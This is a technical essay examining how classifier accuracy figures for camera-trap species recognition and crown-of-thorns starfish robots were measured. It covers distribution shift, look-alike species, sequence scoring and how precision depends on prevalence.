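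Even the figures for familiar sites are somewhat optimistic. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date made the test harder, as vegetation and species changed with the seasons. A deployed robot always works after its training data was collected, so it faces the harder test.

The iWildCam task in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, uses a similar design on a larger scale. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 129,809 training images from 243 camera traps, a test set of 8,154 images from the same traps, and another of 42,791 images from 48 different traps. The main score is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each species. A species with 20 pictures counts as much as one with 20,000, so a program can't score well by recognising only the common animals.

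### Large pretrained models at new sites

Recent species models start with far more data. SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared it with DeepFaune-SSA, a model for sub-Saharan Africa. DeepFaune-SSA's classifier was a general image model fine-tuned on 52,292 images from the region. The test images came from datasets in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were not used to train DeepFaune-SSA. DeepFaune-SSA identified the correct species in 90.1 percent of images, compared with 53.0 percent for SpeciesNet.

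SpeciesNet found an animal in 97.7 percent of images but named a species in only 57 percent, and 93.6 percent of those names were correct. In most of the other images it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these broader labels as errors in SpeciesNet's figure because they wouldn't trigger an alert for a particular species. For a robot that injects or poisons, a broad label is a reason not to act, so the more relevant figure is the share of species names that were wrong, about one in sixteen.

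The African results also suggest that a split by site can be too lenient, apparently because a new camera in a familiar project is an easier test than a new project. DeepFaune-SSA's developers kept all the images from each camera in one set, and the classifier still had a macro F1 of 0.991 on their test images. On the three new datasets, the full system's macro F1 was 0.902, although it missed the animal in only 1.6 percent of images.

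In the British test, SpeciesNet labelled 59.0 percent of images correctly, compared with 88.8 percent for the regional model Fergus built. Fergus chose that model's animal detector partly by its results on the same images, so the comparison slightly favours the regional model.

In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that matches images to species names, at 546 camera traps. They tested it *zero-shot*, meaning without training it on images from the site. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90 percent at 161 traps but was between 50 and 80 percent at 162 others.

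Those conditions were favourable because Jeon and colleagues gave the model a list of the species at each site, used only images in which a detector was highly confident of an animal, and analysed the rarest species separately. The model's average confidence at a site was only moderately related to its accuracy there. A team therefore can't judge from confidence scores alone whether the model will be accurate at a new site, and needs some labelled local images to find out.

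### Known look-alikes and unknown species

A classifier can confuse look-alike species that it was trained on. In the African test, Fergus found that DeepFaune-SSA labelled 93 impalas as common duikers, 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos. Many of these errors were in infrared images taken at night. SpeciesNet's recall was 22 percent or less for rhinoceros, aardvark, roan antelope and common duiker, though its broad labels were counted as misses.

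The pangolin and bongo errors are the most worrying for a machine that acts on its identifications. Neither animal occurs in the three datasets, so every "giant pangolin" and "bongo" label was wrong, even though the system was 90 percent accurate overall. If the pangolin had been the target, the machine would have acted only on the wrong animals. Removing species that don't live in an area from the possible answers prevents some of these errors, and SpeciesNet applies such a filter by country, but filtering doesn't help where the target and its look-alike live in the same area.

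Taking several pictures of an animal doesn't always correct a misidentification. Beery and colleagues show a burst of three pictures of a bobcat, all of which the classifier labelled "cat", with an average confidence of 0.82. A feral-cat trap that required three matching labels before firing would have fired on this bobcat.

A classifier's overall accuracy can leave out the mistake that matters, such as confusing two similar species. Fergus suggests a feeder that uses a classifier to give contraceptive bait to Britain's invasive grey squirrels but not to its protected red squirrels. The MammalWeb test included only three images of red squirrels, all from one sequence, so its accuracy of 88.8 percent over 20,212 images gives almost no indication of how often such a feeder would open for a red. An existing design weighs the animal instead, and its developers expect a 450-gram threshold to keep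 out all reds and admit over 90 percent of greys.

A species that the classifier has never trained on is a different problem, because the correct answer isn't on the list. Most classifiers compute a raw score *s* for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here p_k is the probability of class *k*, and the sum runs over all the classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. If a real starfish gets raw scores of 4 for starfish, 1 for coral and 0 for sand, its probability of being a starfish is 0.94. An unfamiliar animal might match all three classes poorly and score 1, −2 and −3. Its probability of being a starfish is also 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A high confidence score therefore means that one known class fits much better than the others, even if none fits well. A later section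 covers ways to catch such cases while the robot is working.

Unfamiliar species are common in new regions. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, warn that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" there because both the backgrounds and the species are new. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) presents a test that combines both changes. Even a current model can lack a local species. DeepFaune, for example, has no class for muntjac, a small deer that is invasive in Britain, so it cannot identify one correctly.

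### Rare classes, hidden animals and doubtful labels

Some species appear in front of cameras much more often than others. At the traps that Jeon and colleagues studied, the two most common species made up about 71 percent of the images on average, while the two rarest together had about 49 images. Ordinary training favours the common species because they contribute most of the loss. In the Canadian study, recall averaged 97 percent for classes with more than 1,000 training images, but 75 percent for classes with fewer than 500, where it varied widely from class to class.

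Partly hidden animals are effectively another rare class. A coral branch can cover a starfish's arms, and a camera trap may record only a tail. In one of Beery and colleagues' bursts, the model labelled a bobcat in an unusual pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. The next frame showed only a blurred tail, and the last was empty. Biologists label such frames by flipping back and forth through the burst. A test that leaves out the hard frames will overstate how well the classifier performs in the field.

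Labellers miss animals on land as well as in murky water. DeepFaune-SSA produced 904 false positives when Fergus ran it on its original test images, but 854 of these were boxes where nobody had marked an animal. Many of the 854 were real animals that the labellers had missed, so the reported precision of 88.7 percent was too low. Missing labels in training data can also teach a detector to ignore animals that are hard to see.

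Disagreement between experts, such as over where to drop young corals, also limits what a score can show. Suppose two ecologists agree on 80 percent of images. A program that copied the first one perfectly would score only 80 percent against the second. Raine and colleagues conclude that their system, at 77.8 percent, is about as accurate as an ecologist, but they leave measuring disagreement between experts to future work, so nobody knows what a second ecologist would have scored. Two or more experts should independently label at least part of any test set, and the team should publish how often the experts agree.

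Raine and colleagues also tried to save experts' time by having general AI models produce labels. With expert labels for each patch of seabed, the classifier's average F1 was 87.4 percent. It fell to 73.3 percent when the model CLIP extended experts' whole-image labels to patches, and to 70.5 percent when ChatGPT-4o did all the labelling. Precision for patches suitable for coral fell further, from 82 to 63 and then 50 percent, so with ChatGPT-4o's labels, half the patches the classifier chose as suitable were not.

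### A starfish detector trained on synthetic images

Teams with few pictures of their target can try to make more. *Efficient underwater ecological monitoring with embedded AI* (2025), published in *Frontiers in Marine Science*, describes a starfish detector whose developers did this with a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two neural networks. One turns random numbers into images, the other is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs, and both improve with training.

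The way the developers split their images limits what their score can show. They took 2,437 labelled images from the CSIRO dataset, which covers one reef on one day, added synthetic images and split the mixture 80:20. The paper doesn't mention keeping images of the same video, starfish or reef together, so near-identical images may be on both sides of the split. If the developers trained the image generator before splitting the data, the synthetic images may also carry details of the test images into the training set.

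The paper reports a precision of 0.927 and a recall of 0.903 for the fast version of the detector, which is meant for underwater robots. But its results table for that version lists 44 true positives, 5 false positives and 3 false negatives, which gives a precision of 44/49 = 0.898 and a recall of 44/47 = 0.936. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports an Inception Score of 1,152 for the quality of the synthetic images, but elsewhere gives the same score as 3.82. The standard method can't produce a score of 1,152, because the score can't exceed the number of classes in the network that computes it, normally about 1,000.

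The paper also doesn't show that the synthetic images helped. It mainly compares its detectors with others scored on photographs of everyday objects, not with the same detector trained only on real starfish pictures. The detector still mistook sea cucumbers, branching corals and corals with a radial texture for starfish, with confidence scores of 0.5 to 0.7. Its developers warn that it may have overfitted to artefacts in the synthetic images, and they plan to test it on new reefs. Until someone runs those tests, the paper's score for the detector can't show how it would perform on another reef.

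### What helps

The most direct remedy for known look-alikes is to collect *hard negatives*, which are non-targets that the classifier wrongly accepted. A team runs the classifier on new footage, labels these mistakes and trains it again with them included. In the starfish paper, the generator learned from pictures of starfish, but many of the remaining errors involved corals and sea cucumbers, so more pictures of those would probably have helped more. Some of the negatives should come from each new region, because the most confusing coral on one reef may not grow on another. The team also needs fresh test images after each round, because the old ones have influenced what went into the training set.

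*Augmentation* makes altered copies of real images by flipping, cropping, blurring or recolouring them. It takes little effort and can make a classifier less sensitive to such changes, but it can't add a species or a reef that nobody photographed. Beery and colleagues used cropping, flipping and colour changes in all their classification experiments, and the error still doubled at new sites. Training a classifier to ignore differences between locations gave no improvement either.

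Training a model on images from a new site can make it less accurate there. At 20 of their camera traps, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. Its accuracy averaged 53.2 percent, compared with 75.8 percent without local training. The local data had too few pictures of rare species, and the mix of animals and the background kept changing.

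A more careful recipe raised the average to 82.2 percent. It leaves the original model's values alone and trains a small set of added ones, which preserves more of what the model already knew. It also changes the loss to correct for unequal numbers of pictures:

L = −log( n_y · exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c · exp(s_c) )

Here *y* is the correct class and n_c is the number of training images in class *c*. Multiplying by n_c has the same effect as adding log(n_c) to the raw score. With 4,500 images of deer and 49 of cats, this adds 4.5 more to the deer score than to the cat score during training, so the classifier has to learn a stronger response to cats to compensate. In use, the program omits the added terms and keeps the stronger response. In a related experiment, either change alone made less than one percentage point of difference, but the two together made a substantial difference.

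Even the improved recipe can lower accuracy when there is too little local data. At eight traps with more than a year of images, Jeon and colleagues trained on the local images up to different points in the record and measured accuracy on everything that came later. Training on the first quarter gave 73.1 percent, less than the 76.2 percent with no local training, while training on the first three quarters gave 82.7 percent. Because the test periods differ, these figures aren't exactly comparable, but a team that adapts its robot after one short visit could easily make it worse. The team should keep the old version and compare both on later images before switching.

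A good starting model does not need an enormous number of labelled images. Fergus found that 4,270 cropped images, about 150 per class, gave nearly the same accuracy on MammalWeb as the full 42,719. *Active learning* can reduce the labelling further. The program selects the images most likely to improve it, often those it classifies with the least confidence, and experts label only those. In one study that Fergus cites, 14,100 labels were enough to match the best accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million images.

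Selecting images by uncertainty can miss confident mistakes, however. An expert might never see the bobcat that the classifier identified as a cat in three consecutive frames with a confidence of 0.82. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the confident answers, especially those on which the robot would have acted.

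## The starfish robots' accuracy figures and what each was measured on

Published accuracy figures for starfish recognition rise from 65 percent in 2005 to 99.4 percent in 2018, then drop to 87 percent in 2025. The teams tested on different images, counted different things and used the word "accuracy" for different measures, so the drop doesn't mean that the software got worse.

### Eighty photographs in 2005

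In *Toward Robust Image Detection of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish for Autonomous Population Monitoring*, Clement, Dunbabin and Wyeth (2005) aimed to count starfish in survey photographs. They chose the texture of the starfish's thorns as the cue for detection. They rejected colour because it varies with the animal's age, its location and the height of the camera, and shape because the starfish curls up and hides among coral.

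Their program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. A neighbour gets a 1 if it is at least as bright as the central pixel and a 0 if it is darker. The number of ones describes the pattern around that pixel and stays the same if the whole picture gets brighter. If the ones and zeros alternate too often around the ring of neighbours, the program puts the pixel in a separate category.

The program then takes a region of 450 by 450 pixels and works out what share of its pixels has each pattern. It compares these shares with those of 27 sample textures, 12 of starfish and 15 of coral and other surfaces. The basic measure of similarity is

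L = Σ_b S_b · log(M_b)

where S_b is the share of the region's pixels with pattern *b*, and M_b is the share in the sample. L is highest when the two sets of shares are the same. The full version combines several image scales, so that a starfish can still match a sample if it is somewhat nearer or farther away. The program labels the centre of the region with the best match, moves 50 pixels and repeats. Finally it joins neighbouring starfish squares into blobs, discards the smallest and counts each remaining blob as one animal.

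The Australian Institute of Marine Science supplied 80 test photographs, some with starfish and some without. They varied in distance, angle, depth and focus. The paper reports four main results:

- The program correctly detected the presence or absence of starfish in 65 percent of the images.
- It counted the starfish correctly in 48 percent.
- It failed to find any starfish in 17 percent.
- Its false positive figure was 31 percent.

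The paper gives two meanings for the 65 percent. In the results section, it is the share of all images, including empty ones, in which the program was right about whether a starfish was there. In the conclusion, it is measured only on images that contained starfish, which would make it a form of recall.

If the 65 percent refers to all 80 images, the program was wrong about 28 of them. It missed a starfish in about 14 of these (17 percent of 80), so the other 14 or so must have been images without starfish in which it detected one. Recall depends on how many images contained starfish, which is missing from the text. With 14 misses, recall would be 65 percent if 40 images contained starfish, the same figure as in the conclusion, and 77 percent if 60 did.

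The 31 percent is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't state what it is a share of. If it means 31 percent of all images, about 25 images had a false positive, but by the count above, at most 14 were empty. The other 11 would have contained both a real starfish and a false one. Such an image counts as correct in the 65 percent, although a robot acting on it could inject a coral. The 31 percent could also be a share of the empty images or of all detections.

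In the results, where the program detected a starfish, it marked an average of 77 percent of the starfish's area in the image. The conclusion describes this as 77 percent of "the total COTS in the image" (COTS stands for crown-of-thorns starfish), which sounds like a count of animals. Area and number can differ a great deal. In one photograph of five touching starfish, the program marked the right texture but counted only two animals.

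Most false positives came from photographs taken high above the reef. Images with missed starfish also tended to be taken from high up or slightly out of focus. Some corals had a texture similar to that of the starfish. Clement and colleagues briefly tried looking for the straight lines of the thorns instead, but that method also picked out branching coral.

The paper mentions no separate images for choosing the program's settings, such as the minimum blob size. If the team chose them using the same 80 photographs, even the 65 percent figure is optimistic. Still, Clement and colleagues say which images they used and report both kinds of error, which makes their figure easier to interpret than the much higher later ones.

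### "Well over 99%"

Ten years later, Dayoub and colleagues replaced the sample textures with a *random forest*, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measurements from the image and outputs a class. The share of trees that output "starfish" serves as the probability. They trained the forest on images from underwater footage.

The team tested the program in a laboratory, where a robotic arm moved a camera at different speeds and heights over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. This is a sensible way to test whether the program can follow a starfish while the camera moves, because the team can repeat the same pass with one setting changed. But there is no water between the camera and the picture, so the test adds no haze or sun flicker beyond what the original photograph contained. A flat picture also looks much the same from every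 side, whereas a starfish on a reef may disappear behind a coral branch as the robot passes. Repeated passes over one picture also test the program on only one starfish.

The paper's abstract gives no accuracy figure. The well-known figure comes from IEEE Spectrum, which reported in 2015 that COTSBot had a detection performance of "well over 99%". The article doesn't specify whether this is accuracy, recall or precision, or which images it refers to. The article appeared the month before Dayoub and colleagues presented their paper. COTSBot's first sea trials, completed in early September 2015, tested its mechanical parts and navigation (QUT, 2015). The figure therefore probably comes from recorded footage or the laboratory, not from a robot finding starfish on a reef.

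According to ASME, the team first ran laboratory tests with 3D-printed starfish scattered over a mock reef, but the classifier began to reject them because they differed from real starfish. The team then covered the floor with printed photographs of starfish from the divers' cameras.

The rejection of the plastic models shows that the classifier could reject a crude imitation, though ASME presents it as a sign of how good the classifier had become. A more relevant and much harder test is a living coral with spines of the right size and colour, photographed in the same water by the same camera.

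Training images may also have leaked into the test, because the pictures on the floor came from divers' cameras too. ASME doesn't mention whether the team kept the two sets apart.

### The 99 and 99.4 percent figures

ASME also gives COTSBot a "99 percent accuracy rate" after several hundred runs, usually about 20 a day. The robot had injected many starfish in the sea by then, so this could be much stronger evidence than a laboratory test. But the article doesn't define a successful run. The 99 percent could be the share of detections that were starfish, the share of starfish the robot detected, or the share of injections that hit. A robot that injected 99 starfish and one coral but missed 100 other starfish would have a precision of 99 percent and a recall just under 50 percent.

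In QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018), Dunbabin stated that RangerBot could identify crown-of-thorns starfish "with 99.4% accuracy". QUT's project page repeats the figure in a list of achievements shared by COTSBot and RangerBot. Neither source describes a test set, cites a paper for the figure, or reports false positives and false negatives separately.

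If QUT calculated the 99.4 percent figure as a simple share of correct identifications, the test must have included at least 154 cases, because one error in any fewer would round to 99.3 percent or lower. The figure would be much stronger evidence if those cases were all different starfish and corals than if they were frames of the same few.

The mix of cases matters just as much. Suppose a team cuts reef images into 1,000 patches, of which 10 contain a starfish. Each of these programs makes six errors and is 99.4 percent accurate:

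| Program | Starfish found | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| B | 10 of 10 | 6 | 100% | 62.5% |

Program A would leave most of the starfish alive to eat coral. Program B would find them all, but more than a third of its injections would go into something else. RangerBot may well have been far better than either, but we can't tell from the published figure which of these cases applies. A reef manager needs to know which errors the robot makes before letting it act.

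In its launch announcement, QUT described the next steps for RangerBot as more testing, review and approvals with the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority and others. The 99.4 percent figure was therefore a claim about recognition, not a finding that the robot was ready to inject starfish unsupervised.

### Why 65 and 99 percent can't be compared

ASME describes progress from "about 65 percent accuracy" with the texture method to 99 percent with machine learning. Both figures concern starfish, but they have almost nothing else in common.

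| Source | Figure | Images or setting | Unit counted | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement and colleagues | 65% | 80 photographs at mixed distances | Whole image | 31%, share of what not stated |
| IEEE Spectrum | "well over 99%" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ASME | 99% | Several hundred runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| QUT | 99.4% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

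Distance alone could account for a large part of the apparent gain. The 2005 program did worst on photographs that were blurred or taken from higher up, whereas COTSBot travelled at the height where its cameras worked best. Suppose a program is right on 90 percent of close, sharp images and 40 percent of distant or blurred ones. Testing it on only the close, sharp images instead of an equal mix would raise its score from 65 to 90 percent.

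Some of the gain must be real. According to Vision Systems Design, the QUT team trained COTSBot's system on thousands of still images and on videos from divers who were killing starfish. The 2005 program had 27 sample textures and took more than two minutes per image, while COTSBot processed more than seven images a second. But these figures don't measure how much recognition improved. That would require testing both programs on the same images and counting errors the same way, and none of these sources reports such a test.

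### One day's video in 2021

The starfish images that CSIRO released in 2021 became the basis of a competition on Kaggle, a website where teams try to build the best program for a given task. The organisers gave teams labelled images for training and kept others back to score the entries.

All 35,559 frames come from five areas of one reef in the Swain Reefs, in the south of the Great Barrier Reef. The cameras recorded 24 frames a second, so if the team kept every frame, the set is about 25 minutes of video. Liu and colleagues report "hundreds of individual COTS" in the footage.

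Experts labelled the starfish with help from previously trained detectors, so programs that miss the same half-hidden starfish as those detectors may score better than they should.

Li and colleagues trained their survey detector on this collection and ran it on a computer small enough to fit on a boat. Its best F2 score on the test video was 0.56, with images 1,080 pixels across. At that size the computer processed only 2 frames a second, or 5 in batches of four. Reducing the images to 720 pixels raised the speed to 14 frames a second and lowered the F2 score to 0.53. Further optimisation raised the speed to 22 frames a second, with an F2 score of 0.52.

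A survey might lose little by processing only 5 frames a second, which Li and colleagues regard as too slow for real-time use. The boat moves at most 2.6 metres a second, so it would travel no more than about half a metre between processed frames. With the camera several metres above the reef, most starfish would still appear in more than one frame. The extra detail in the larger images may be more useful than a higher frame rate.

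An F2 score of 0.56 looks dismal beside 99.4 percent, but it is a different kind of number. F2 ignores the easy true negatives that can inflate accuracy. Very different detectors can also have the same score. At a single overlap cut-off, each of these combinations gives an F2 of about 0.56:

- recall of 50 percent and precision of 100 percent;
- recall of 60 percent and precision of 44 percent;
- recall of 100 percent and precision of 20 percent.

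Li and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so it isn't clear which of these their detector resembled. They also don't state the overlap cut-off they used. If they averaged over the competition's eleven cut-offs, some of the shortfall comes from loosely drawn boxes around starfish that the detector did find.

### Counting frames or counting starfish

The score is also low because each frame is scored separately, although detecting each starfish once is enough for a survey. If a starfish is in view for 100 frames and the detector finds it in 60, the other 40 count as misses, even though the starfish has been recorded.

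*Sequence scoring* groups the frames that show the same object and counts each object once. Suppose a video contains 10 starfish, each visible in 10 frames, and the detector finds each starfish in 6 of those frames. It also mistakes 5 corals for starfish, each in a single frame.

| | Scored by frame | Scored by object |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 10 |
| False negatives | 40 | 0 |
| False positives | 5 | 5 |
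| Recall | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 92% | 67% |
| F2 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The detector's output is identical in both columns. Sequence scoring raises the F2 score because the detector has ten chances to find each starfish. But it also has ten chances to mistake each coral for a starfish, so precision falls from 92 to 67 percent. A team that reports only the higher F2 score would leave out precision, the most important figure for a robot that injects starfish.

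Sequence scoring is better for surveys, because their result is a count of starfish. For a robot that injects starfish, the team should score its decision on whether to inject each object it might target. If the robot injects after a confident detection in one frame, a single false detection is enough to cause a wrong injection. If it requires detections in several frames, a test that accepts a detection in any single frame doesn't measure its behaviour.

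### The COTS Surveillance System

The most detailed figures so far come from *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025), a report on a project by CSIRO and the Australian Institute of Marine Science. The system looks for starfish and maps them, but doesn't inject them.

A boat tows a sled about 1.1 metres long at 2 to 3 knots, usually 3 to 5 metres above the reef. Four thrusters keep the sled level and at a set depth, while an operator on the boat watches the view ahead and raises the sled over obstacles. Two cameras point down and take three or four still pictures a second. The developers chose stills over video because each picture has more detail, although the longer gaps between pictures make a starfish harder to follow. The cameras together cover a strip about 10 metres wide, but the starfish detector uses only one of them because the tracker can't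 yet match a starfish that appears in both cameras' pictures.

The detector works on images of 1,344 by 768 pixels, so it doesn't use all that detail. Each camera covers a width about equal to its height above the reef. Assuming the long side of the image runs across the track, a starfish 30 centimetres wide spans about 80 pixels at 5 metres and about 134 at 3 metres. The thinner spines are barely a pixel wide at either height. COTSBot hovered much closer, at 1.1 metres, which is another reason not to compare its 99 percent with the sled's results.

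To detect starfish, one neural network identifies regions of the image that might contain an object, and a second classifies each region as starfish or not and adjusts the box around it. The program then removes duplicate boxes. To follow an animal into the next picture, the tracker estimates how the image has shifted, moves the existing boxes by that amount and merges them with the new detections. The crew sees each detection on a tablet and can mark it as true or false.

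The team collected 640,135 images in about 50 hours of towing the sled over six trips. It set aside 1,499 images, with 1,004 labelled boxes around starfish, for testing. It then scored four versions of the detector, each trained on more images from the sled than the one before.

| Labelled starfish boxes used in training | Average recall, by image | Peak F1, by image | Average recall, by starfish | Peak F1, by starfish |
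|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,014 from the competition images | 49.9% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 4,205 more from the sled project | 76.4% | 79.4% | 81.7% | 82.6% |
| 1,538 more | 84.3% | 84.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 2,461 more | 87.4% | 87.2% | 92.9% | 91.7% |

*Peak F1* is the highest F1 score at any confidence threshold. The final version's average precision was 87.5 percent by image and 92.7 percent by starfish.

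The detector in the top row was trained on competition images containing more than 26,000 boxes, but it did poorly on the sled's pictures, which came from a different camera. Adding only 16 percent more boxes from the new project raised its peak F1 by 15 points.

In the table, the first detector's peak F1 rises from 64 percent when scored by image to 84 percent when scored by starfish. The sequence test, which scores by starfish, counts an animal as found if at least one box in the detector's track overlaps a true box well enough. The test set has only 61 starfish, but each is visible in 16.5 images on average, which gives about 1,000 boxes.

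The detector's misses weren't spread evenly among the starfish. If the first version had had a random 50 percent chance of finding a starfish in each image, the chance of missing it in all 16 of its images would have been 1 in 65,536. Its average recall by starfish was about 80 percent, so it must have missed some animals in nearly every picture of them. Some of these were probably in view only briefly and others well hidden, and more pictures of the same kind would not have helped much in finding them.

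### What the 87 and 91 percent figures leave out

The report's summary gives "accuracy" figures of 87 percent for detecting starfish and 91 percent for tracking them from image to image, but both are peak F1 scores. A track needs only one good bounding box to count as correct, so the 91 percent doesn't directly measure tracking or show how often the tracker lost a starfish and counted it again.

Elsewhere, the report states that the first version found about 64 percent of the starfish at a precision of 80 percent. Those figures would give an F1 of 0.71, but its highest F1 at any threshold was 0.64. The 64 percent therefore can't be recall at that precision, and is almost certainly the F1 score mistakenly reported as recall.

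Bainbridge and colleagues give the final result as about 92 percent of starfish found, with 93 percent precision. With 61 animals, that means roughly 56 found, 5 missed and 4 false tracks. Finding one more or one fewer starfish changes recall by 1.6 points, so the margin of error is wide. The apparent dip between the first two versions, from 84.1 to 82.6 percent, could come from a single animal. The report acknowledges that these figures are noisy.

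The test score is probably higher than the detector would achieve in the field. The peak F1 uses whichever threshold works best on the test images, whereas a crew has to set one in advance. The developers also describe responding to failures on the test images by adding training images until the detector did well enough. Even if none of the added images came from the test set, the test results guided the training, so the test set was partly a validation set.

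The report doesn't state whether the team kept whole reefs or trips out of training. The team probably kept the pictures from each pass over a starfish in the same set, because 16.5 pictures at three or four a second cover about five seconds of towing, roughly the time a starfish would stay in view. Random shuffling would have split those pictures between the two sets. But other starfish from the same reef and day could still be in the training set.

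Starfish are also far more common in the test images than in the whole collection. They appear in 918 of the 1,499 test images (61 percent), while annotators labelled them in 7,070 of the collection's 640,135 images (about 1 percent). An ordinary survey would therefore include a much larger share of images without starfish, in which the detector could raise false alarms, and its precision there could be well below 93 percent.

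Even 93 percent would be too low for a robot acting alone, because about 7 in every 100 injections would go into something other than a starfish.

### Half-hidden starfish and feeding scars

The detector has the most difficulty with partly hidden starfish. The central disc is distinctive, but a few arms sticking out from under a ledge look much like some sponges and corals. Bainbridge and colleagues write that they tuned the detector to favour false positives over misses, and that it rarely misses a starfish. In the test figures, however, misses and false positives are about equally common at the threshold quoted in the report. The crews may have used a lower threshold in the field.

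Recall is also measured only against the starfish that people noticed when they scanned the huge collection by eye, which excludes any starfish completely under a coral.

For this reason the team added a second task, finding the white scars that starfish leave on coral when they feed. Scars stay in place and remain visible for several days, while starfish move and can hide during daylight. When starfish are scarce, scars can be a better sign of their presence than sightings of the animals. But bleaching, disease, grazing fish and coral-eating snails also leave white patches, and even trained divers have trouble telling the causes apart.

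The program gives a scar score to each block of 8 by 8 pixels. The final version's peak F1 was 40 percent, and its IoU with the experts' outlines was 25 percent. These are the same result in two forms, because for areas

IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

and 0.40/1.60 = 0.25. The report compares this 40 percent with the 87 percent for starfish and judges both against a target of 80 percent. But the scar figure counts pixels, and a program could find every scar and still score badly if it outlined them loosely.

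In the field, the scar program produced so many false positives that the control crews couldn't review them all, which confirms that loose outlines aren't its only problem. The developers added a filter to hide low-confidence detections, but still advise reading the output only as "none", "some" or "many" scars.

More training images may not solve this. The number of labelled scars grew from 13,281 to 16,321 between the last two versions, but the peak F1 stayed at 40 percent. According to the report's summary, more images should resolve the problem. A later chapter suggests that the program will probably also need a better method, which fits the evidence better.

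The 80 percent target is somewhat questionable, because a single cut-off can't suit both maps that a person checks and injections that nobody checks. Bainbridge and colleagues treat an F1 above 0.8 as good enough for operational use, though they also write that a model needs more training and tuning if its mistakes have serious consequences.

### No scores by water or light

The report doesn't break its results down by water clarity, light or depth. It says the detector may need more training for deep water and dark images, and that the current models may not cover the full range of weather, times of day and reefs. In turbid water, the sled's operators bring it closer to the bottom to get usable pictures, but the report includes no measurement of how much this helps.

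The team already has much of the information it needs to report precision and recall separately for different survey conditions. The survey software has fields for visibility, cloud cover, tide and sea state, and the system stores the sled's estimated height in each image file. But with 61 starfish in the test images, most conditions would have too few to give reliable figures, so the team would first have to label many more animals from murky and dark surveys.

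## From an accuracy figure to the expected number of wrong actions

If 1 percent of the objects a classifier examines are starfish, it can label every object "not a starfish" and still be 99 percent accurate. That equals the accuracy ASME reported for COTSBot, but a robot relying on this classifier would never kill a starfish.

To estimate how many corals a robot will inject by mistake, a reef manager needs the robot's recall and false positive rate, and the *prevalence* of the target, which is the share of examined objects that are targets.

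### Why precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a robot examines N objects, of which a share π are targets. Call its recall R and its false positive rate F. There are πN targets, and the robot correctly acts on πRN of them. There are (1 − π)N non-targets, and it wrongly acts on (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the number of right actions divided by the number of all actions, so N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

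Take 100,000 objects, a recall of 99 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, which makes F 1 percent.

| Prevalence | Targets | Right actions | Wrong actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The robot is 99 percent accurate in every row, but at 1 percent prevalence it injects as many non-targets as starfish, and at 0.1 percent it injects ten times as many. The base rate fallacy is expecting an accurate system's positive answers to be right no matter how rare the target is. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of this fallacy in programs that search pictures of structures for rare damage.

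Solving the formula for F gives the false positive rate that a robot needs to reach a chosen precision P:

F = R · π/(1 − π) · (1 − P)/P

If 1 percent of the objects are targets and the robot recognises 99 percent of them, 99 percent precision requires a false positive rate (F) of about 0.01 percent, or one error in 9,900 non-targets. If only 0.1 percent are targets, F must be about one in 100,000.

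Teams rarely measure this effect, because they usually can't tell which of their detections in the field were false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured it outside robotics in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their program treated each sudden move in the price of a stock-index future as an official economic announcement, and they checked its detections against the official calendars. In the first set of candidate moments, all were real announcements and none of the detections was false. In the second, 82 percent were real and 9 percent of detections were false. In the third, about 10 percent were real and 82 percent of detections were false. Averaging the precision from the first two sets would give an estimate of 95.5 percent for the third. The formula predicted 17.7 percent, and the actual precision was 18.3 percent.

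Recall and the false positive rate carry over to new places better than precision does, but not perfectly. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image tasks, treats both rates as inherent properties of a method. But in Huang and colleagues' data, recall was 90 percent in one set and about 67 percent in the other two. A reef with more spiky corals would give a starfish-detecting robot more non-targets and also raise its false positive rate.

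A test set full of targets is a particularly poor guide to the false positive rate. Starfish appear in 61 percent of the COTS Surveillance System's test images but in only about 1 percent of the whole collection. Suppose a program that sorts images had 92 percent recall and 93 percent precision on a test set with that mix. Out of 1,000 images, it would find 561 of the 610 with starfish and raise about 42 false alarms in the 390 without, a false positive rate of 11 percent. At the same rates, in 1,000 ordinary survey images it would find about 9 of the 10 with starfish and raise about 107 false alarms, so its precision would be about 8 percent. This example shows how far precision can fall when targets are rarer than in the test set. It doesn't estimate the real system's performance, because that system's figures count starfish, not images.

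### A successful cull lowers precision

As the robot kills starfish, prevalence falls, and precision falls with it even if the software doesn't change. On the reef with 1,000 starfish among 100,000 objects, the first pass kills 990 and leaves 10. With the same error rates, a second pass would kill about 10 more and make about 990 more wrong injections.

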